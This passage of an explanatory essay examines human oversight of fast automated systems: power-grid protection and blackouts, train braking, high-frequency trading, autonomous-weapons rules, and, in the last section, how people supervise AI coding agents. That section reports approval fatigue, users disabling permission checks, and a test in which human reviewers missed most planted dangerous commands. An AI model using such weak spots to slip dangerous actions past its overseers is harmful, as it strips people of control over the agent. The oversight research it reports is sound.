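where *f* is the normal frequency, *d* is the shortage as a share of demand, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could meet all demand. If an isolated European grid with an *H* of four seconds loses a tenth of its supply, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. If it falls much further, power stations disconnect to protect their turbines, and the shortage grows.

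Load shedding prevents this by automatically disconnecting customers in steps. In continental Europe it starts at 49 Hz, and by 48 Hz it should have cut off nearly half of demand. Nobody could choose in 1.6 seconds which districts to disconnect, so engineers choose them in advance.

Sometimes the shortage is too large for load shedding to correct. In July 2025 an overloaded line in the Czech Republic tripped, and an area lost its two remaining connections to the rest of the grid. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, reports that load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency and the isolated area collapsed immediately.

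### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The outage began a few minutes after 4 p.m., and some parts of the United States had no power for two days. Problems had been building for more than two hours in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid.

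At 1:31 p.m. a power station near Cleveland shut down, which made the area more dependent on power from outside. At 2:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room failed without warning, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and tripped, though none was carrying more than its rated load. Other grid companies telephoned to report problems, but the operators were slow to believe them because their own screens showed nothing unusual.

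Smaller lines then overloaded and failed one after another. Just before 4:06, a backup relay on another major line, between the Sammis and Star substations, measured a high current and a low voltage and disconnected the line, although, as in the example above, there was no short circuit. Over the next seven minutes the failure spread across the region, and more than 500 generating units shut down. Most of the relays involved worked as designed. Some of the disconnections limited the damage by separating most of New England from the failing grid, which allowed it to keep its power.

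Investigators concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that eventually lost power, could have prevented the blackout if done before the Sammis-Star line tripped. Frequency-based load shedding could not have done this in time, because the frequency was still close to normal. The region had enough generation but too few working lines to carry the power to Cleveland. Operators therefore had to black out part of a city deliberately, but they did not know this was necessary. Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits them well, since they had working switches but faulty information about the grid.

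Until 4:06 the operators had time to act but lacked the knowledge they needed, and after that even a well-informed operator would have had very little time. Reforms addressed both problems. In 2005 Congress made reliability rules mandatory, and utilities must now keep trees away from major lines. Relays must also generally leave an overloaded line connected at loads up to 150% of its rating. A line can carry a moderate overload for a while before it overheats, which gives operators time to reduce the load.

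### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Excessive voltage caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the first of this kind in Europe. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators.

Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

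Starting about half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid swung rhythmically twice, for a few minutes each time. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the voltage was dipping during the swings. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage, but it was still within its limits at 12:32.

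The voltage then climbed further. In 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it when the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Each loss of generation raised the voltage and made another more likely. Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and another 928 megawatts was lost within the next two seconds.

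At 12:33:19 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The last link to France tripped five seconds later, and by then the grid had collapsed. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the experts' report, shows that this was unusually fast. Spain's voltage was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds, but Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage only after 30 seconds.

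Some of the controls that might have held the voltage down were automatic and others were not:

| Control | How it operated in Spain | What happened on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional power stations | Automatically | Several absorbed less reactive power than required |
| Wind and solar plants | In fixed proportion to output | Absorbed less as their output fell |
| Shunt reactors | By hand | About 58% of capacity was connected at 12:32 |
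| Lines and transformer settings | By hand | Operators had reconnected lines to damp the swings |
| Overvoltage protection | Automatically | Disconnected plants, which raised the voltage |
| Load shedding | Automatically | Disconnected customers, which raised the voltage |

An operator who reacted as soon as the voltage began to climb had 57 seconds before the Granada transformer tripped. That is a little longer than the ship's officer needed in the earlier example, but at first there was little to notice. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the voltage on the grid side of the transformer was 417.9 kilovolts (kV) when it tripped, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. The operator would also have had to decide that this was not another temporary swing, then choose which reactors to connect and switch them on. According to pv magazine, operators had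 no live display of the gap between the reactive power they required from generators and what they were getting. In France, according to Bialek, about half of the shunt reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises quickly.

It is less certain that automatic reactors would have prevented the Spanish blackout. The grid's operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for generators that failed to adjust continuously to the voltage. The company had an interest in blaming the generators, and the Spanish regulator later opened an investigation into both the company and the generators. But reactors do switch in large steps, so they are a poor substitute for continuous control. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the experts' simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the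 cascade. The unused reactors could have provided some of this capacity, but only automatic switching could have connected them in time.

Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Low frequency triggered it, but the frequency was falling only because high voltage had disconnected so many power stations. Designers had planned for a shortage of generation, and the trigger could not distinguish that usual cause from high voltage. Cutting off customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and lightened the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further. Bialek notes that the blackout would have happened even without load shedding.

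Many power plants also disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. A cautious setting protects the owner's expensive equipment, and the owner loses little from an occasional unnecessary disconnection. Everyone else on the grid bears the risk that many plants disconnect together. The high-frequency traders and other firms that withdrew from the market during the Flash Crash of 2010 had a similar reason for caution.

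The experts made 22 non-binding recommendations. They want plants to respond to the actual voltage, and Spain to keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other countries do. They also want grid operators to check the plants' protection settings and prepare emergency measures for fast voltage changes. Power Magazine reports that the experts recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, but Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation, to analyse the problem in detail and consider a common European approach.

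Since March 2026, Spanish wind and solar plants that pass a test have been able to adjust the voltage in response to real-time instructions. By the end of October, plants totalling 15 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts had qualified, according to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (Acosta, 2026). In the meantime, Red Eléctrica has scheduled more gas-fired power stations to keep the voltage steady, which costs consumers money.

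Restoring the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power stations failed, so operators had to reconnect them from neighbouring regions. Because a restart is slow and can fail, engineers can't make a grid safe by having it shut down at the first sign of trouble.

### Trains that brake if the driver does not

Railways first automated the check that the driver was awake. A driver-vigilance device stops the train if the driver fails to respond. On a typical German train, the driver holds down a pedal and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, a buzzer sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the train brakes after another 2.5 seconds. A train at 300 km/h can travel nearly 3 km in the 35 seconds before the brakes apply.

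A driver can also keep responding to warnings without paying attention to the line ahead. Britain's older warning system sounds the same horn for a caution signal as for a red one, and brakes the train unless the driver presses a button. Drivers on busy lines press it many times a day. In 1999 a driver acknowledged the warnings, passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another train, killing 31 people.

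Automatic train protection checks the train's speed instead of the driver's alertness. Equipment on the track or a radio link transmits the distance to the next point where the train must stop, along with any speed limits. A computer on board then calculates a braking curve, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. If the train can slow down by *a* metres per second every second, its stopping distance from speed *v* is

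*d* = *v*² / (2 × *a*)

A train travelling at 300 km/h (83.3 metres per second) and braking at 0.7 m/s² takes about two minutes to stop, over a distance *d* of about 4,960 metres. A driver who braked on first seeing an obstacle 1 km ahead would still hit it at about 268 km/h. High-speed trains show the permitted speed on a screen in the cab because drivers can't see far enough to rely on signals beside the track.

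If the driver waits five seconds before braking, the train travels another 417 metres. A system that allows for this delay must warn the driver about 5.4 km before the stopping point. If the driver doesn't brake in time, the computer applies the brakes, and the driver can't override them just by pressing a button.

This reverses the usual arrangement of a human on the loop, because the person acts and the machine supervises. The driver keeps practising the task and knows how the train is behaving, which avoids much of what Bainbridge warned about. Allowing the driver five seconds means the next train must follow five seconds further behind, which reduces capacity only slightly on a line with a train every three minutes. But the computer also needs a margin for wet rails and worn brakes, and a very cautious margin can noticeably reduce the number of trains a line can carry.

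### Positive train control in the United States

Automatic train protection existed for decades before most American railways adopted it. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been sending text messages and never braked. A month later Congress required the American version, positive train control, on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous materials. The system must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movement through a wrongly set switch.

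Congress gave railways until the end of 2015 to install automatic protection, then extended the deadline to 2018, and allowed many railways until the end of 2020. Railways had to equip thousands of locomotives, obtain radio frequencies and make their systems work on each other's tracks. Freight trains made the work harder because their braking distance depends heavily on their length, load and the slope. The railways finished in the last days of December 2020, with about 57,500 miles of track covered. Freight companies had spent more than $10 billion and commuter railways more than $4 billion.

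People died because of the delay, in two Amtrak derailments where working positive train control would have slowed the train. In 2015 a train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. In 2017 another took a curve in Washington State far too fast and derailed, killing three.

In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration, the national safety regulator, estimated that requiring positive train control would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth over 20 years. About 250 people a year die at American level crossings, which the system does little to protect, so the same money might have saved more lives there. Collisions of the kind that automatic braking prevents were already rare, and the railways had to equip a vast network to prevent them, so the estimate doesn't mean that the braking works badly.

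### Earthquake braking in Japan

Japan's high-speed trains, the Shinkansen, brake for earthquakes without human action. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, more destructive ones. When seismometers on the coast or beside the track detect a dangerous earthquake, the system cuts the power to the overhead wires. The trains detect the loss of power and apply their emergency brakes.

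If the fast waves travel at 6 km per second and the destructive ones at 3.5, the gap between them 100 km from the source is

100 / 3.5 − 100 / 6 ≈ 12 seconds

Braking at 0.7 m/s² for 12 seconds reduces a train's speed by about 30 km/h. A driver who took five seconds to respond would lose almost half of that reduction. A seismometer close to the earthquake's source can provide more time, because its signal reaches the trains far sooner than the seismic waves do.

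During the great earthquake of 11 March 2011, a coastal seismometer triggered braking about 70 seconds before the strongest shaking reached the trains, enough time to slow a train from 300 to about 124 km/h. No train carrying passengers derailed, though an empty test train did near Sendai. Trains close to the source benefit much less, because at 20 km they have only about 2.4 seconds before the strong shaking arrives. In 2004 a Shinkansen train derailed at around 200 km/h near the centre of an earthquake in Niigata, but nobody aboard was hurt. Operators accept false alarms because an unnecessary stop usually causes only a delay. Staff decide when the trains may move again.

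Even a train is not always safe when it stops. In 1972 a fire broke out on a Japanese train in the Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped, as the rules required, and 30 people died, most of them from the smoke. The railway then changed its rules so that a burning train would keep going until it left the tunnel. At Wenzhou in China in 2011, automatic protection halted a high-speed train after lightning damaged the signalling equipment. The same damage left a signal behind the train showing green, and a second train ran into the first, killing 40 people.

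## Rules that slow machines down to human speed

Japan's trains have to brake within seconds of an earthquake because seismic waves travel at several kilometres per second, and no rule can slow the waves down. High-frequency trading firms try to react within millionths of a second mainly because their rivals do, so the time they have depends on how fast other people act rather than on how fast a physical danger develops.

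Some machines have to act fast because of physics, and others because their competitors do. To tell the two apart, imagine everyone involved taking an extra tenth of a second. On a power line with a short circuit, the damaging current would flow for about twice as long. On a stock exchange, some prices would adjust a tenth of a second later, and hardly anyone saving for retirement would notice. A rule can give people more time when the speed comes from competition, provided it binds all the competitors. Weapons involve both kinds of speed. The flight time of a missile already in the air is physical, but the pressure to fire before the enemy does is competitive.

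### The race between Chicago and New York

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied the E-mini futures contract, which trades in Chicago, and a fund that trades in and around New York. Both track the same 500 American companies, so when the price of one moves, the other should follow. Until it does, a firm can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk, which is called arbitrage.

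In 2005 these opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and by 2011 they lasted 7. Competition normally shrinks profits, but the typical profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract. Faster technology meant firms had to be quicker to win the money, but the amount available stayed much the same. Budish and colleagues estimated it at about $75 million a year for this pair of investments alone. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13.

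They blamed the way exchanges handle orders, one at a time and in order of arrival, so that being first by any margin wins the whole trade. The two prices move together almost perfectly over minutes but hardly at all over a single millisecond, because one of them has to move first. Each time that happens, the other price is briefly out of date, and the fastest firm can trade at it.

Ordinary market data don't show these races, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records for about nine weeks of 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). They made up about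 a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

The average prize in a race was just over half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move). Together, the races cost investors about 0.005% of what they traded, or $5 on a trade of $100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper, and that they were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London measurements.

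### Two traders and an auction

Suppose a dealer in New York offers 10,000 shares of the fund at $100.00, and a price jump in Chicago makes them worth $100.05. The first firm to buy them gains $500 at the dealer's expense. Firms A and B compete for opportunities like this, which are worth $20 million a year in total. They are equally fast, so each wins half. Either could rent a slightly faster link for $6 million a year.

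| | B keeps the old link | B rents the faster link |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the old link | A and B each earn $10 million | A earns nothing, B earns $14 million |
| A rents the faster link | A earns $14 million, B earns nothing | A and B each earn $4 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $4 million more by renting the faster link, and the same is true for B. So both rent it, and each earns $4 million instead of $10 million. Neither is then faster than the other, and together they have spent $12 million a year. The dealers who lose the $20 million recover it by charging investors a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

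Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then match them all at a single price. If A's link saves 0.1 milliseconds, A beats B into an auction only if the news comes in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the interval, which happens once in 1,000 times. The rest of the time, both firms bid in the same auction and push the price up towards $100.05, unless the dealer has already withdrawn the offer. The speed advantage is then worth about $20,000 a year, so nobody would pay $6 million for it.

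A tenth of a second is still shorter than a person's reaction time, so these auctions would not let anyone approve individual trades. They would, however, let firms run safety checks with less risk of losing trades to faster rivals. In a race that lasts 10 microseconds, a firm that spends a millisecond checking its order for errors will lose. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the same check would make the firm miss the auction only about 1% of the time. Removing the reward for speed could therefore make it easier for firms to use automatic limits of the kind Knight Capital lacked.

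### Thirty-eight miles of cable

IEX, a small American exchange, makes incoming orders travel through about 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay protects orders that IEX adjusts automatically to match the best prices on other exchanges. When a price changes elsewhere, a fast firm may send IEX an order to trade at the old price. While that order is in the coil, IEX's computer receives the new price without the delay and updates the orders it manages, so the fast firm can't trade with them at the old price.

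An equal delay for everyone doesn't end the race. If A is 10 microseconds faster than B, it is still 10 microseconds faster after both have waited 350. A dealer who has posted an ordinary fixed offer on IEX also gains nothing from the delay, because the dealer's message to cancel goes through the same cable as the order trying to take the offer. To address this, IEX won permission in 2020 for a new type of order that its computer reprices when it predicts that the market is about to move.

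When IEX applied to become a full exchange, competitors and some trading firms objected that US rules required exchanges to make their quoted prices available immediately, which they said IEX could not do if traders had to reach its prices through a coil of cable. They also warned that the market would become harder to understand if every exchange invented its own delay. The SEC approved IEX in June 2016, deciding that a delay of less than a millisecond was too short to matter. Three and a half years later, few other exchanges had adopted a similar delay. The New York Stock Exchange's parent company had copied it on one of its smaller markets in 2017 and removed it in 2019.

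Batch auctions have spread even less. Cboe runs auctions in Europe that last up to a tenth of a second, but alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in an auction every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading.

One reason is that exchanges profit from the race. They sell trading firms fast data feeds and space for computers next to their own. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim add in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that an exchange that introduced auctions might attract investors at first, but its rivals could copy the design and compete away the gains. The first exchange would have gone to the trouble of persuading regulators and customers for only a brief advantage. A regulator could avoid this by imposing the change on all exchanges at once, as US regulators did with circuit breakers.

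Auctions also expose dealers to more risk as the interval between them grows. A dealer who buys shares in one market usually wants to offset the risk in another straight away, but can't while waiting for the next auction. The risk is small when auctions are a tenth of a second apart, but dealers would charge a good deal more for taking it if the interval were the half a minute or more that a person might need to judge a trade.

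### What directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on how much machines may decide in war, directive 3000.09, sets no time limit. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

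The required human judgment can come long before the weapon fires. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes an explanation by Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service that this judgment does not require manual control, only broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. An officer could study an area, decide to deploy a weapon there, and let it choose targets on its own.

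Officials sometimes describe the policy differently. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, said the policy did not require this. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved, so the official's statement is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

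The directive relies more on an operating envelope, the conditions within which a machine may act by itself. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. This control works at any speed because people set the boundaries beforehand.

The directive allows for the speed of attacks by exempting supervised systems that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from review by senior officials, but not from its requirements for human judgment and realistic testing. The operator must also be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", though the directive doesn't define this in seconds. The operator of the C-RAM gun reportedly has half a second to override it, so it is doubtful that anyone operating it could meet this condition in practice.

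Any of the senior reviewers can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of granting such a waiver and give its reasons.

The 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the department does not seem to have published a new text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks, and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops.

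### The Senate's draft

Congress has considered writing parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. The draft would also bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

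None of these requirements sets a minimum time, so a weapon with a working stop button could seem to satisfy the draft even if its operator had only a second to use it. The records would be useful however fast a system acts, because they help people correct it afterwards. Investigators of the 2003 F-18 shootdown had no such records. The draft would also set up a central store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

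Enforcing the rules might be harder than passing them. The draft makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two thirds. The draft also endorses wider use of autonomous weapons, so it is meant to set conditions for them rather than slow their adoption.

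The House of Representatives wrote a looser version. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the department a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate's version would put much more of the policy into law, but doesn't settle whether the Pentagon could still waive the review.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The watchdog group POGO described the defence bill as "almost done" in the autumn. The same Senate bill would permit a new drone command, but a Pentagon memo of 30 November still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for one (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two chambers may have changed the rules on autonomous weapons while negotiating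 a final text.

### A five-second minimum

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted targeting (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes adding to the law a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could require a longer delay where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

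The minimum would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming munitions, including C-RAM and Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles by destroying rockets within milliseconds. Viteznik writes that physics sets the time available in those cases. Commanders could also waive the minimum for operational need.

Her main evidence comes from drivers taking back control from a self-driving car. Drivers given less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of the traffic. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Five seconds falls in the middle of that range. For an upper limit, she cites research on telling friend from foe in combat, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

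The driving research is less encouraging than this suggests. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed people clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their recall of the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20. Knowing an object's speed could have helped the Patriot crews distinguish an aircraft from a missile. A driver also sees the road directly, whereas a weapons officer often sees only a symbol that a computer has already labelled.

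The combat research doesn't support an upper limit on thinking time either. A display that lags by ten seconds gives its user old information, whereas an officer who waits ten seconds in front of a live display keeps receiving new information.

Viteznik also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003, and says the crew had under ten seconds to decide. The British inquiry put it at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed five-second minimum and still fired, because they had no second source of information. Viteznik acknowledges that the rule might not have saved the aircraft.

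People can make the wrong decision even with good information and hours of experience. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a battle. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, and it wounded two other Rangers. A few more seconds to look at the same reports probably would not have changed the outcome. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, because he thinks machines can't judge intent among civilians and rubble, but he believes an AI system that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped prevent the mistake.

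### Judgment or the form of it

The ship's officer in the earlier example takes 10 seconds to notice a track, so five seconds would run out before the officer had noticed it. The officer could still press "approve" at the end, and the record would show that the rule had been followed. Britain's nuclear regulator allows operators 30 minutes to give them time to understand a fault, and five seconds is too short to understand a complicated targeting decision.

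Besides setting a delay, the rule would have to limit how many targets each person reviews at once. If a system proposes 12 targets together and starts a five-second timer for each, all the timers run out at the same time, and the officer has less than half a second per target on average. Giving each target its own five seconds would take a minute.

Nor does Viteznik's wording clearly settle whether, when the five seconds run out, the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone objects.

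Even a short minimum delay would stop designers from building a weapon that attacks people faster than anyone could cancel the attack. It would also allow time for simple checks, such as noticing that a target is on the wrong side of a river or, as the strike group's lawyer did during the Gettysburg shootdown, that a friendly symbol has just appeared on it. Five seconds is enough to see such a symbol, but not to work out which of two conflicting displays is right.

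### An opponent who does not wait

An exchange can impose an auction on every trader because all orders pass through its computer, but no one can hold back the shots of two armies in the same way. Suppose two robotic combat vehicles on opposing sides detect each other at a distance of 3 km, and both have guns whose shells travel at 1,500 metres per second. One fires after a second, and its shell arrives two seconds later. The other has to wait five seconds, so it is hit two seconds before it may fire.

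If both sides waited, neither would lose anything, so this is a competitive deadline like the one the two trading firms face. A treaty could in principle require both to wait. But the delay would be a software setting that an army could switch off just before a battle, and inspectors would find it much harder to verify than the number of missiles.

Viteznik recognises that a delay could put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded faster systems, and relies on waivers for such cases. Yet commanders would want waivers most in fast battles between well-armed opponents, where the machines most outpace their supervisors. The Pentagon's leadership already leans towards speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "speed wins". They suggest requiring the department to tell Congress whenever a waiver of directive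 3000.09 lasts longer than expected. The same requirement could keep waivers of a minimum time from becoming permanent.

But many targets can't shoot first. Viteznik's opening example is a small attack boat approaching an aircraft carrier's escorts. At 50 knots, the boat covers about 130 metres in five seconds, and from 10 km away it needs more than six minutes to arrive. Unless the boat carries long-range missiles, the officer has time to compare the radar track with a camera image, radio the boat and ask another ship's crew what they see. Crews could delay a strike on a parked vehicle or a building for hours. In these cases, a rule that required crews to use the time they had would protect more people than a five-second minimum, and would put them at little disadvantage even against an opponent who followed no such rule.

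## How people oversee general-purpose AI agents today

Most tasks people give general-purpose AI agents can wait, as a strike on a parked vehicle can. An agent repairing a program can stop for an hour while someone reads what it proposes, and usually only the hour is lost. Cyberattacks are an exception because an opponent sets the pace. Elsewhere, supervisors are short of time mainly because agents take so many steps and work for so long.

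### Where a person can step in

An AI model by itself only produces output, such as text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to software that treats some of this output as requests to use a tool, for example to run a command or submit a web form. The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output. Because every action passes through this software, the software can hold a request until a person or another program has checked it.

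Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's online shop. The agent reads 40 files, edits three, runs the shop's tests a dozen times and then proposes the changed code. The programmer could oversee this work at several points:

| Form of oversight | What the programmer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | Agrees to every command before it runs | Approves without reading |
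| Approving classes of action | Lets the agent read files and run tests, but not delete or publish anything | A permitted command does something unexpected |
| Watching and interrupting | Follows the work and stops it if it goes wrong | Notices too late |
| Reviewing the result | Reads the new code before the shop uses it | Misses what the agent did along the way |

A person who approves each of an agent's steps is in the loop, and one who watches it work is on the loop. Approving classes of action sets an operating envelope. A programmer who only reviews the result is out of the loop while the agent works, but still decides whether to use the code. Reviewing only the result suits software well, because faulty code does no harm until someone runs it. But the review comes too late to stop the agent from sending an email or deleting a file while it works.

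A person's reaction time matters little when an agent must ask permission before acting, because the agent waits for an answer. It matters more when the person is only watching, because a command that wipes a database can finish within a second. The number of requests is a larger burden. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the programming agent Claude Code, says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that permission prompts require programmers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. At 200 prompts a day and 20 seconds each, a programmer would spend about 67 minutes a day reading them.

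### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, but this took effort to set up. They could also turn the prompts off, which was unsafe in most situations.

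Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users supervised an AI agent. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. The study found that the share was over 40% among people who had used the agent about 750 times. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.

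The two trends are consistent because a user who approves each step can simply refuse a bad one, while a user who has stopped approving steps has to interrupt the agent. Experienced users were therefore moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. Even they let more than 90% of turns finish uninterrupted, and the figures don't measure how many of those turns someone should have stopped.

Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a person could easily follow them. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The January figure is longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display. In a later study by Anthropic, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

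Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". It cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete half of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Since the model would fail at the other half, whether users should give it more freedom depends on how easily they can find and repair the failures.

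By the summer of 2026, many users had largely stopped relying on permission prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Half of command-line users had written rules to allow certain commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

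Users approved 97% of the prompts that remained, but most of these requests were probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. A user may reject a plan because another approach seems better, so not every rejection caught a safety problem. Knowing what they want done helps users judge a plan, but judging a single command may take technical knowledge that they lack or time that they won't spend.

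### One dangerous command

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. The researchers then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automatic check Anthropic built to replace the prompts.

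| | Dangerous commands blocked, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automatic check | 937 | 89% |

The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those. If a person had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

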